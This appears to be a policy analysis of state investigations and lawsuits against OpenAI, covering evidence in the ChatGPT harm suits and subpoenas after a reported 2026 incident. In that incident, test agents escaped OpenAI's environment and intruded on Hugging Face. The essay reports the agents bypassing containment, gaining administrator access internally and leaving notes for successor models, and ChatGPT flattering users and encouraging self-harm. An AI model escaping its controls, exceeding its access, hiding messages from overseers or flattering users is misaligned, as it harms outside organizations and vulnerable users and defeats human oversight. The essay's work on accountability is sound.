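Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, alleging unfair and deceptive practices and a public nuisance. According to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), Attorney General James Uthmeier told reporters that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings. But in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", a common legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot vouch for directly. The complaint cites no documents that the state compelled OpenAI to produce and no test conversations by the state's own staff.

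| Florida's allegation | Evidence the state cites |
|---|---|
| OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable for almost any task | OpenAI's advertisements, social media posts and website |
| ChatGPT often gives wrong answers | Outside studies, news reports and cases in which courts fined lawyers for citing invented rulings |
| ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves | Chat transcripts quoted in families' lawsuits and news reports |
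| ChatGPT helped people plan killings | Transcripts quoted in a lawsuit by a victim's widow and in news reports, and no source for some exchanges |
| ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous advice | Test conversations by outside researchers |
| ChatGPT flatters users to keep them talking | An OpenAI blog post, a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations, and one user's chat log |
| OpenAI rushed safety testing, and Altman misled colleagues about safety | Current and former employees quoted in the press, and testimony from another lawsuit |

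Compulsion did contribute to the last of these, but it came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, not from Florida. That case produced a deposition of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and trial testimony from a former board member. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his diary to the jury. Florida took this material from the public record. It is good evidence of what executives thought, but Musk's lawyers chose their questions for a dispute about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, not about harm to ChatGPT's users.

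Florida's figures on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, are weaker evidence than they appear. Florida cites the Washington Post's finding that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The Post analyzed conversations that users had shared through public links, which are not a random sample, and a chatbot may also say "yes" often because the true answer is often yes. The other figures come from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who studied the chat log of Allan Brooks, a user who had come to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, but this is only one user's log, and Florida gives no comparable figures for ordinary users. A direct test would put each claim to ChatGPT twice, once from a user who believes it and once from a user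 who doubts it, and count how often the verdict changes.

Florida also relies on OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had given answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Adam Raine used GPT-4o before he died by suicide at 16. However, the admission concerned an update that OpenAI had released a few days earlier and then withdrawn, and Raine died on April 11, before that update came out. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have flattered users too, but the admission does not establish this. OpenAI's test results for each version might, and investigators can subpoena them.

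Results from outside tests need similar care. Florida, citing a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, states that chatbots including ChatGPT supported a depressed teenager's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month "90% of the time". Clark presented the same fictional cases to ten chatbots, so the figure means that nine of the ten went along with the idea, and is not a rate for ChatGPT alone.

The company's records would easily settle some of Florida's other allegations. The state alleges that Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the dangers of advanced AI, but that the team received 1% to 2%. OpenAI's 2023 announcement promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years, so the two percentages may not be shares of the same total. Usage records would show how much computing power the team received. Dated test reports would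 show whether OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only a week, as Florida alleges.

According to Condon, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, including from mental health professionals, and that it had cooperated with police in two shooting cases.

### The eight-state suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states' main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety about products that cause harm. Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence so far as limited and largely known already, and gives chat logs and whistleblowers'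 accounts as examples. It varies by allegation:

- **Misleading claims of safety.** The states point to OpenAI's public statements, including its pledge of computing power for safety research and the ages of 12 and 13 that it gave as suitable for its app.
- **Encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice.** Iowa, for one, cites lawsuits by parents, as Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reported. Those suits in turn quote the children's conversations.
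- **Knowing about the dangers.** The states rely on whistleblowers and other insiders.
- **Releasing AI agents that hacked other companies.** The states cite OpenAI's own public admissions.

None of these accounts mentions a document that a state had compelled from OpenAI, or a state's own test conversations.

The states could sue on this evidence because consumer protection law concerns what a company told the public. Texas used the same approach against Pieces, but Pieces had advertised a number, while "safe" has no agreed error rate. OpenAI can argue that a product with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes fail badly however careful its maker is, and it said in its statement on the suits that "no system can be perfect". The states can reply that parents deserved a warning even if such failures are rare. OpenAI's argument depends on how often ChatGPT gives harmful replies, while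 the states' argument depends mostly on what OpenAI knew, which its internal documents can show.

OpenAI also said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that every incident in the complaints might predate that release. The states answered that it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had said the week before that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

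Now that they have sued, the states can usually ask to test or sample OpenAI's data. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. Suing separately also lets each state use its own laws. But because the suits are separate, judges in nine state courts, including Florida's, may have to rule on similar requests for the same records. Texas sued later in October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*) and California in November (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

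### What a test account can reach

State investigators could have run test conversations before suing. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran such conversations while posing as teenagers. According to Florida's complaint, the chatbot typically gave a brief warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, an extreme diet or self-injury. Such a test is strong evidence that the version the researchers used could produce that advice, but much weaker evidence of what happened to a particular user.

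One reason is that OpenAI replaces its models. Florida attributes several deaths and Brooks's delusions to conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so when Florida sued in June, its staff could no longer repeat those conversations in the app.

ChatGPT also adapts to each user. Since 2024 it has been able to use a user's earlier conversations, and OpenAI turned this feature on by default. A new test account has no such history. Investigators with a victim's complete log could send the model the same messages in the same order, but its replies would soon differ from the originals, and the victim's next message would no longer fit the conversation. Engineers who replay a car's camera images through new software have the same problem. OpenAI also predicts users' ages and gives minors more protection, so testers need to know whether the software has treated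 their account as a child's.

The same question can also produce different answers. In a medical study that Florida cites, two people described nearly identical symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to an AI chatbot. It told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Suppose ChatGPT gives a harmful reply to a certain message once in 200 times. An investigator who sends the message 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

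(1 − 1/200)^20 ≈ 0.90

By the rule of three, it would take about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

Even 600 attempts would show only how ChatGPT responds to that message, not how many people send messages like it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. If one in 200 of them received a harmful reply, 6,000 people a week would be affected, and if one in 20,000 did, 60 would. Outsiders can estimate the rate of harmful replies to messages they invent, but only OpenAI has the messages people actually send.

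### Chat logs as evidence

The chat logs investigators have used so far come mostly from the accounts of victims and suspects. Families can often open a dead relative's account, and police can obtain a suspect's. Florida prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and then opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office.

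A complete log can resolve disputes that selected quotations cannot. Florida alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in Adam Raine's discussions of suicide. OpenAI stated in its reply to his family's lawsuit that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both could be true if the chatbot gave that advice and then continued the discussion. The full log would show what followed each of those messages and whether the messages became less frequent over time.

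Logs like these cannot show how often such conversations occur, because families sue over the worst cases. Investigators need a random sample to estimate that. If they obtained 20 million randomly chosen conversations, and one in 100,000 contained a reply encouraging self-harm, the sample would contain about 200 such conversations. That count would rarely vary by more than 28 by chance, so investigators could estimate the rate to within about 14%.

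Finding those 200 conversations is harder. Reading the whole sample at one minute per conversation would take 333,000 hours, or about 167 years of full-time work, so software would have to pick out suspicious conversations first, as the filter did at Pieces. Suppose it flagged 2,000 and readers confirmed that 160 were harmful. The readers might then check 10,000 random unflagged conversations for misses and find none. The rule of three would put the harmful share of the unflagged conversations below 0.03%, but 0.03% of 20 million is 6,000, so the total could be anywhere from 160 to about 6,160. To limit the possible misses to 160, readers would have to check 375,000 unflagged conversations and again find none, which would take three people about a year at the same pace.

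A sample of separate conversations also breaks up a user's history, although some of the worst harms seem to develop over weeks or months. It over-represents heavy users, since a person with 500 conversations is 50 times as likely to appear as a person with ten. Investigators could instead choose users at random and read everything each one wrote. This would answer the question better, but it would intrude much further on people who have done nothing wrong and make them harder to anonymize.

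A court has already ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample on this scale. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York. To see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, they asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

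State investigators could ask for a sample on similar terms. They would need the irrelevant conversations too, so that they could calculate a rate and decide for themselves what counts as a match. They could not simply reuse the publishers' sample, which ends before the 2025 and 2026 deaths that Florida describes. Investigators concerned with children would also need each user's age group, which OpenAI could attach without giving names. For each conversation, state investigators would also want the model version, any stored memories the model drew on, and a record of whether OpenAI's safety software had flagged it.

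Wang and Stein were also supervising a lawsuit, with a protective order limiting who could see the data. Before a suit, it is less clear what data an investigator can obtain. Federal privacy law restricts what companies that carry or store people's communications may disclose about their customers. In its 2025 orders, the FTC told the chatbot companies that, to the extent the law covered them, they should not hand over users' communications beyond what it had specifically requested. The FTC left open whether the law did cover them. It asked for users' complaints only in a form that did not identify anyone.

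Investigators also have to act before the conversations are deleted. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep output it would otherwise have deleted, and that duty lasted until September. The FTC asked each of the seven chatbot companies how long it keeps users' data and how soon it erases the data after a request. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the eight states want courts to order OpenAI to delete data. As at Rite Aid, deletion would protect the people in the records but destroy evidence of what happened to them, unless the court first set aside a sample.

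## OpenAI's testing incidents: the subpoenas of 2026

State officials can study ChatGPT from an ordinary account, but they couldn't do this with the AI models behind a second set of inquiries into OpenAI, because the company was still testing them. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, left OpenAI's test environment and intruded on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

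In the other cases, people outside the developer usually had evidence for investigators, such as the alert logs in Rite Aid's stores and families' ChatGPT transcripts. Nobody had bought the system that intruded on Hugging Face, so investigators had no deployer to subpoena and no customer complaints to read. State officials relied on press reports that named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. Trying the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have helped little, because OpenAI ran the July test without the filters that stop its products from pursuing high-risk hacking.

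The only outside witnesses were the organizations the agents had intruded on. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, in which it counted more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It also found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Records like these describe what happened on the victim's systems, but an investigator has to ask OpenAI what instructions it gave the agents, which safeguards it had switched on and what its staff had noticed beforehand.

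### The preservation letter

On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of the intrusion, of how OpenAI discovered it, and of any earlier incidents (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General's Office, which led the group, presented the letter as a demand for transparency, but the letter did not require OpenAI to produce documents or answer questions.

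A preservation letter does not compel disclosure, but a company must generally keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit. A company can hardly claim it did not foresee one after 15 attorneys general have warned it about court sanctions for destroying evidence. The warning was particularly useful here because test data piles up quickly, which may give a company good reasons to delete old logs. The letter quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and that they generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

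The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish employees for protected whistleblowing, and asked it to stop all evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. They did not have a court order for either request. They relied on "public reporting" for their account of the facts, as the states did in the chatbot suits. By the end of October, eight of the 15 attorneys general were suing OpenAI.

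### Alabama's sixteen requests

Alabama, which had signed the letter, issued a subpoena on August 20. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, said he wanted to uncover the facts about the threats "rogue AI" poses to companies and consumers, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* gave OpenAI 25 days, until September 14, to respond to 16 requests. The table groups them by subject, with the number of each request in brackets.

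| Subject | What Alabama requested |
|---|---|
| The July intrusion | All documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it (2); every network, account and device involved (3); how OpenAI became aware of it (4); the harm it caused (10) |
| Safeguards | A detailed description of the safety measures in those tests (5) and the related documents (6); policies for the safe evaluation of any model (14) |
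| People | Everyone at OpenAI involved in the intrusion or the tests (1); everyone who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing (8) and the related documents (9) |
| Other incidents | Models finding or using login details for public services (11, 15); other unauthorized intrusions (12); notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves (13) |
| The model and the tests | The unreleased model (7); all past and current evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking (16) |

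Four of the requests (1, 3, 5 and 8) require OpenAI to write something new, such as a list of names or a description. Eleven cover "all" documents or materials on a subject. The request about harm covers only documents "sufficient to ascertain" it.

Alabama asked for a list of the networks and people involved in the July intrusion, but for other incidents it asked only for documents. OpenAI could comply by sending thousands of pages and leaving Alabama's staff to find and count the incidents. A request to identify every other incident, with its date, the model involved and who detected it, would have produced a list. The subpoena already defined "identify" for events, so this request would have taken one more sentence.

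Most of the requests follow the letter's categories, sometimes word for word. The subpoena usefully broadens one of them, from any "prior incident" of unauthorized access to "other incidents", which includes any that happened after July. It also requires OpenAI to add documents it obtains after its first response.

Alabama's August 20 subpoena defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" using an OpenAI blog post as it stood on August 6 and Hugging Face's timeline as it stood on August 19. Fixing the dates prevents later edits from narrowing the inquiry, provided that somebody saved copies of the pages. Using the companies' own accounts also makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it does not know which events Alabama means. The FTC did much the same in 2023 when it borrowed OpenAI's list of safety challenges.

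Some of Alabama's requests refer to the same blog post without giving a date. Request 7 uses the post to identify the unreleased model, and requests 15 and 16 quote it. If OpenAI changed the post's description of the model, the two sides could end up arguing about which model Alabama meant.

If OpenAI has destroyed a document, the instructions also require it to identify who did so, when and why. This requirement covers only records that once existed. According to the Reuters report quoted in the 15-state letter, monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If so, OpenAI may have no monitoring records for them. The subpoena requires OpenAI to state when it has nothing responsive, and a statement that it has no monitoring records for a test of a model with hacking skills would be revealing.

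The person who compiled the response also had to sign an affidavit of compliance, swearing that they had made a "diligent, complete, and comprehensive search" and that OpenAI had withheld nothing except on grounds of legal privilege. OpenAI therefore could not redact a passage because it contained a trade secret or might help hackers, unless Alabama agreed.

No employee can honestly sign the affidavit as the requests stand, because Alabama defined "relating to" as relevant "in any way", and nobody can swear to have found every document that relates so loosely to the safety of any evaluation. The two sides would need to agree on a narrower search before a careful person could sign. A sworn statement about that search would be more useful to Alabama than a heavily qualified one about everything.

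### Whether "all materials" includes the model

Request 7 seeks "all materials" relating to the unreleased model. Read literally, this could include the model's weights, which are numbers in a file. Alabama did not define "materials", but it defined "document" as any record of whatever nature, including an electronic one, and adopted the definitions in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which cover numbers recorded in any form.

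The rest of the subpoena seems written for emails and reports. Its instructions call for documents as page images, with no more than 1,000 images to a folder, on a CD, a DVD or an external hard drive. If the model had a trillion weights and a page could hold 1,000 of them, the weights would fill a billion pages and a million folders. OpenAI could instead supply the original file, as the instructions allow for spreadsheets and databases, but a state law office would then be keeping a model with advanced hacking skills on a portable drive.

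OpenAI would object, and a judge would probably ask what the weights could prove that documents could not. A similar objection kept the source code of nH Predict from the plaintiffs in the Lokken case. The weights would also be harder for Alabama to use than the source code would have been for those plaintiffs, because running the model would require powerful computers and specialist staff.

The weights alone would not recreate the July agents either (about 700 took part, according to Xinhua). Those agents also depended on OpenAI's instructions, the tools it gave them, the test environment and the absence of the usual filters. Alabama could seek records of all this under Request 2, and those records would explain more than the weights would.

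The subpoena requires OpenAI to produce what it has and answer written questions, but not to run the model for Alabama's staff or let them enter their own prompts. The closest it comes is an instruction to preserve the "functionality" of proprietary databases, so that Alabama's staff can search them as OpenAI's employees do. That would apply to a database of test logs, which would be valuable, but it would be a stretch to call a language model a database of documents.

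### Objections to the breadth

Under the *Morton Salt* test, OpenAI could argue that the demand was too indefinite or asked for irrelevant material. Alabama made the first argument easier by telling OpenAI to read "and" and "or" in whichever way would make the requests "as broad as possible". But courts usually narrow demands that are too broad, and some of these requests need much more narrowing than others.

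Reviewing the records of the July intrusion is manageable. At one minute for each of the 17,000 actions that Hugging Face counted, it would take one reviewer about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Request 16 has no such limit, because it covers every evaluation of a certain kind, with no start date. Alabama could reasonably insist on complete records for July and accept documents "sufficient to show" what happened in the other evaluations, wording it had already used in asking about harm.

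OpenAI might do better to question Alabama's authority. The subpoena relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, yet none of its 16 requests covers OpenAI's advertising or its public statements about safety. The company could argue that an accident during internal testing, however serious, did not deceive any consumer. The fact that no consumer had been cheated counted against West Virginia's subpoenas to environmental groups.

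Alabama has a good answer, because OpenAI sells products to Alabamians and has told the public that it tests its models safely. The test records bear directly on whether that was true. California later made this argument the core of its lawsuit. Alabama did not need to demand OpenAI's statements because they were already public.

### Naming employees who raised concerns

Request 8 is harder to defend. It requires OpenAI to provide the names and contact details of every employee, officer and agent who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Raising such concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so the list could include most of the safety staff, with little indication of which warnings mattered.

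Investigators have a legitimate reason to identify employees who reported problems. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the intrusion. The distinction matters because OpenAI would have known about any signs it ignored, but may only have been careless if it missed them. An employee who reported a problem in June could settle the question, but investigators need to know who that person is to interview them.

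But the request makes the company list its internal critics. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact with two outside auditors, METR and Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Even if the firings were justified, other employees could conclude that it is safer not to put concerns in writing. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about donors in *First Choice*.

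The 15-state letter had asked OpenAI not to retaliate, but such a request gives employees little protection. Alabama could have first asked for the concerns from the months before July and let OpenAI replace each name with a code. It could then have asked for the few names it needed, or invited employees to contact its office directly.

Request 8 may also miss the most useful witnesses. OpenAI could read "every employee, officer, and agent" as current staff only, which would leave out anyone who raised the alarm and then left. Because Request 9 seeks documents only about the people named in response to Request 8, it would also miss that person's warnings, though Request 14 might still bring in some of them.

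### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in early September. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and announced it the next day. According to Duball, Bonta wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Members of a U.S. Senate subcommittee had also written to Altman for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

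Bonta sued on November 16, 47 days after serving that subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When the state asked for details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", OpenAI allegedly refused. The state describes the response to its subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, which gave only general descriptions of selected incidents.

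The state makes all of its allegations "based on information and belief", as Florida did for most of its own. The phrase understates the evidence for the figure of 80, because OpenAI admitted that figure directly to Bonta's office, though apparently not in a document produced under subpoena.

The redactions matter especially here because the recipients of the letters are the only outside witnesses. If the redactions conceal who they are, California cannot ask them for their own logs. Attorney-client privilege would be a weak reason for redacting a letter that OpenAI had already sent to an outsider. Protecting the recipients' security would be a better reason, but OpenAI could address this by giving the state an unredacted copy in confidence.

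Three different counts of the incidents are in circulation, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Count | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing | OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office, according to the state |
| 27 | Such incidents that OpenAI had made public | The complaint, as Xinhua reported it |
| 100 | Outside organizations that OpenAI notified about its models' activity | OpenAI's September 30 update, as Duball reported it |

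*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) described all 80 or more incidents as undisclosed, but Xinhua reported that OpenAI had published about a third of them. The 100 notices cannot account for the rest, because one incident may affect several outside organizations and another may affect none. For example, California alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself.

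Nor does the figure of 80 establish how often OpenAI loses control, because the state gives no total number of tests. It is also a count of the incidents that OpenAI knows about, and OpenAI learned of the most serious one from its victim. With a full list, California could estimate how many incidents nobody has noticed. Suppose OpenAI's own review found 80 incidents, outside organizations independently reported 20, and 15 of those 20 were also on OpenAI's list. OpenAI would have found 75% of the incidents that outsiders noticed. If it had found the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 107:

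80 ÷ (15/20) ≈ 107

The two lists together contain 85 incidents, so about 22 more would be on neither list. The real number would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes OpenAI's search look more thorough than it was. Even this rough estimate requires the dates and details that OpenAI allegedly would not provide.

### What the suit has to prove

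The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring customers and the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, and that its testing is a public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) described the suit as an effort to force the company to change its business practices. The size of the penalties may explain why money is secondary. Each of the two defendants faces at most $2,500 per violation, so the total would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled.

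California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the incident showed that the company had underestimated what its models could do, according to KQ2. If that was an honest mistake, the attack was harder to foresee than the state alleges. But a company can also underestimate a danger because it did not look for it properly.

The evidence that would decide between them is mostly inside OpenAI: its pre-test estimates of the models' hacking ability, the plan for the test environment, and any alerts in the preceding weeks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. So if a monitoring system flagged an agent in June, investigators would need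 to know whether any employee opened the alert. The notes that agents reportedly left for their successors would likewise be evidence of knowledge only if staff found them before July.

California did not get such documents from its subpoenas, if its account of OpenAI's response is accurate. It could have asked a court to enforce them and waited. Instead it sued over the incidents, which lets it seek the same records through civil discovery, under a judge's supervision, and question OpenAI's staff under oath. No court ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026.

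### What OpenAI published

OpenAI rejects the accusation of secrecy. In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It said it had published a technical report and a separate independent report it had commissioned, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases. It accused California of singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. In the parts of the statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain why it had withheld details from the state.

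Both sides may be describing their dealings accurately, because OpenAI could have been open about the Hugging Face intrusion and much less open about dozens of others.

Much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own publications. In an August 26 report, published 19 days before Alabama's deadline, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. In its September 30 update, OpenAI said it had notified 100 organizations and explained what prompted a notice, such as a model bypassing an organization's security controls. By California's account, its subpoenas had produced little beyond such public material. If so, the public reports explained the July failure more fully than the subpoenaed material did.

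The subpoenas may still have affected what OpenAI published. A company that expects to hand over its records has a reason to publish its own account first, and OpenAI issued its August report six days after Alabama's subpoena. The dates don't show whether it would have published as much without the pressure.

In a voluntary report, the company chooses which questions to answer and how to word the answers. OpenAI said that the July incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers. Alabama or California could resolve the ambiguity by having OpenAI answer a written question under oath.

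The independent report deserves more weight than the company's own, because the reviewers' reputations depend on its accuracy. But OpenAI commissioned it, just as Meta paid for Guidehouse's reviews. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, separately imposes reporting duties.

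### The 2025 restructuring agreement

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, unlike Alabama's, had a say when OpenAI wanted to reorganize its for-profit business in 2025, because the company is headquartered in California, is incorporated in Delaware, and began as a nonprofit. That September, they warned OpenAI's board that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, according to a statement reproduced by MLex (2025).

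The new structure puts a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the nonprofit's control. After a review of more than a year, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings decided not to object to the recapitalization, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (October 28, 2025). Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports that Jennings wanted to ensure that the pursuit of profit did not dilute the company's safety mission and that the nonprofit kept control.

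Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Some critics thought the agreement was too weak. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, urged Bonta to revisit it to protect the public interest and the nonprofit's assets.

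The agreement gave California leverage in two ways. Bonta already had a relationship with OpenAI's leadership, and said his office had been engaged with the incident "since the start". That may help explain why OpenAI told his office about the 80 incidents at all. The agreement also lets California ask whether the committee did what OpenAI had promised, whereas Alabama has to argue that unsafe testing amounts to deceiving consumers.

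The committee should have left records, which would be among the most useful documents in the case. If the committee reviewed the unreleased model before the July test, its minutes would show what it knew about the model's hacking ability and which safeguards it thought were enough. If it did not, the reason might be that the promise covers only models that OpenAI is about to release. In that case, the committee would not review the most dangerous stage of testing, when the usual filters are off.

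California had a binding agreement and jurisdiction over a company based in San Francisco, but this leverage did not get it the documents. By its own account, the state received blog posts and redacted letters. It sued both the for-profit company and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, but not for breach of the agreement.

Delaware has since issued its own subpoena. Baker (2026) reported it on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, about a year after Jennings approved the restructuring. Unlike Alabama, Delaware reviewed the nonprofit's control over the business, so Jennings's office can ask what the nonprofit's board knew about the tests. The board's papers would show whether anyone outside the research teams had approved running the models without their usual safeguards.

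## Which added access rights would help

Delaware may learn from its subpoena who approved OpenAI's tests, but it cannot use the subpoena to rerun them. A legislature could give investigators the right to rerun tests, along with several other rights, and a few laws already do. Each right helps answer only some of the four questions about an AI system: what the company knew, what the system did, how often it did so, and what it would have done with a different input.

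| Right | What it helps to answer | Where it could have made a difference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs, kept and sampled | What the system did, and how often | Rite Aid's employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts | Privacy of the people in the logs |
| Query access, including to withdrawn versions | What it would have done with a different input | Florida could not repeat users' conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Security, computing and staff |
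| Power to order a test | How often, and what it would have done with a different input | Rite Aid could have rerun its matches against a shorter watchlist | Work for the company, and staff to check it |
| Internal access | Why the system responds as it does | Investigators could look for a fault that someone planted in training | Trade secrets, security and specialist staff |
| Vendors' duty to inform deployers | What both companies knew | California's hospitals could have sent in their vendors' test results | Some trade secrets |
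| Mandatory incident reports | What happened, and a minimum count | OpenAI would have had to describe more than 80 incidents | Staff time, and the risk of exposing security flaws |

### What Texas can demand

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, known as HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. After a consumer complains through a state website, the attorney general can send the company a CID and ask for:

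- high-level descriptions of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and safeguards
- the type of data used to train it
- any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance
- its known limitations
- any other relevant documents that the investigation reasonably needs

The Texas attorney general needs only one complaint to compel disclosure, not reasonable suspicion, as Tech Policy Press explains in *Texas just created a new model for state AI regulation*. Federal agencies already have similar freedom under *Morton Salt*.

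These requests mainly help establish what a company knew. They don't include the right to query the system or order a test. A company that uses no metrics can truthfully answer that it has none. A high-level description can also reveal very little, since the maker of a résumé tool could reply that it outputs a score for each applicant. An investigator who wanted test reports or logs would have to rely on the last item.

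Other provisions make the evidence harder to use. A company breaks the Act's ban on discrimination only if it intends to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem and documents the fix in that time. The state also cannot collect a penalty under the Act over a system that nobody has deployed, such as the unreleased model in OpenAI's July test.

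Under the Act, a company that discovers its own violation through testing is not liable for it. This could lead to better evidence, because it gives companies a reason to run the tests that Rite Aid never ran. The protection may go too far, because the Act does not exclude harm that occurred before the test.

### Logs that companies must keep

Logs show what a system did and, if they are complete, how often. A useful log records each input and output, the software version, the instructions in force and what an employee did with the result. Lenders must keep much of this by law, but Rite Aid's first vendor had no way to record whether an alert was correct.

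The European Union's AI Act will require companies that build or use high-risk systems, including many hiring and credit tools, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The six-month minimum is also short. Gene Lokken's family, for example, sued UnitedHealth at least ten months after his injury.

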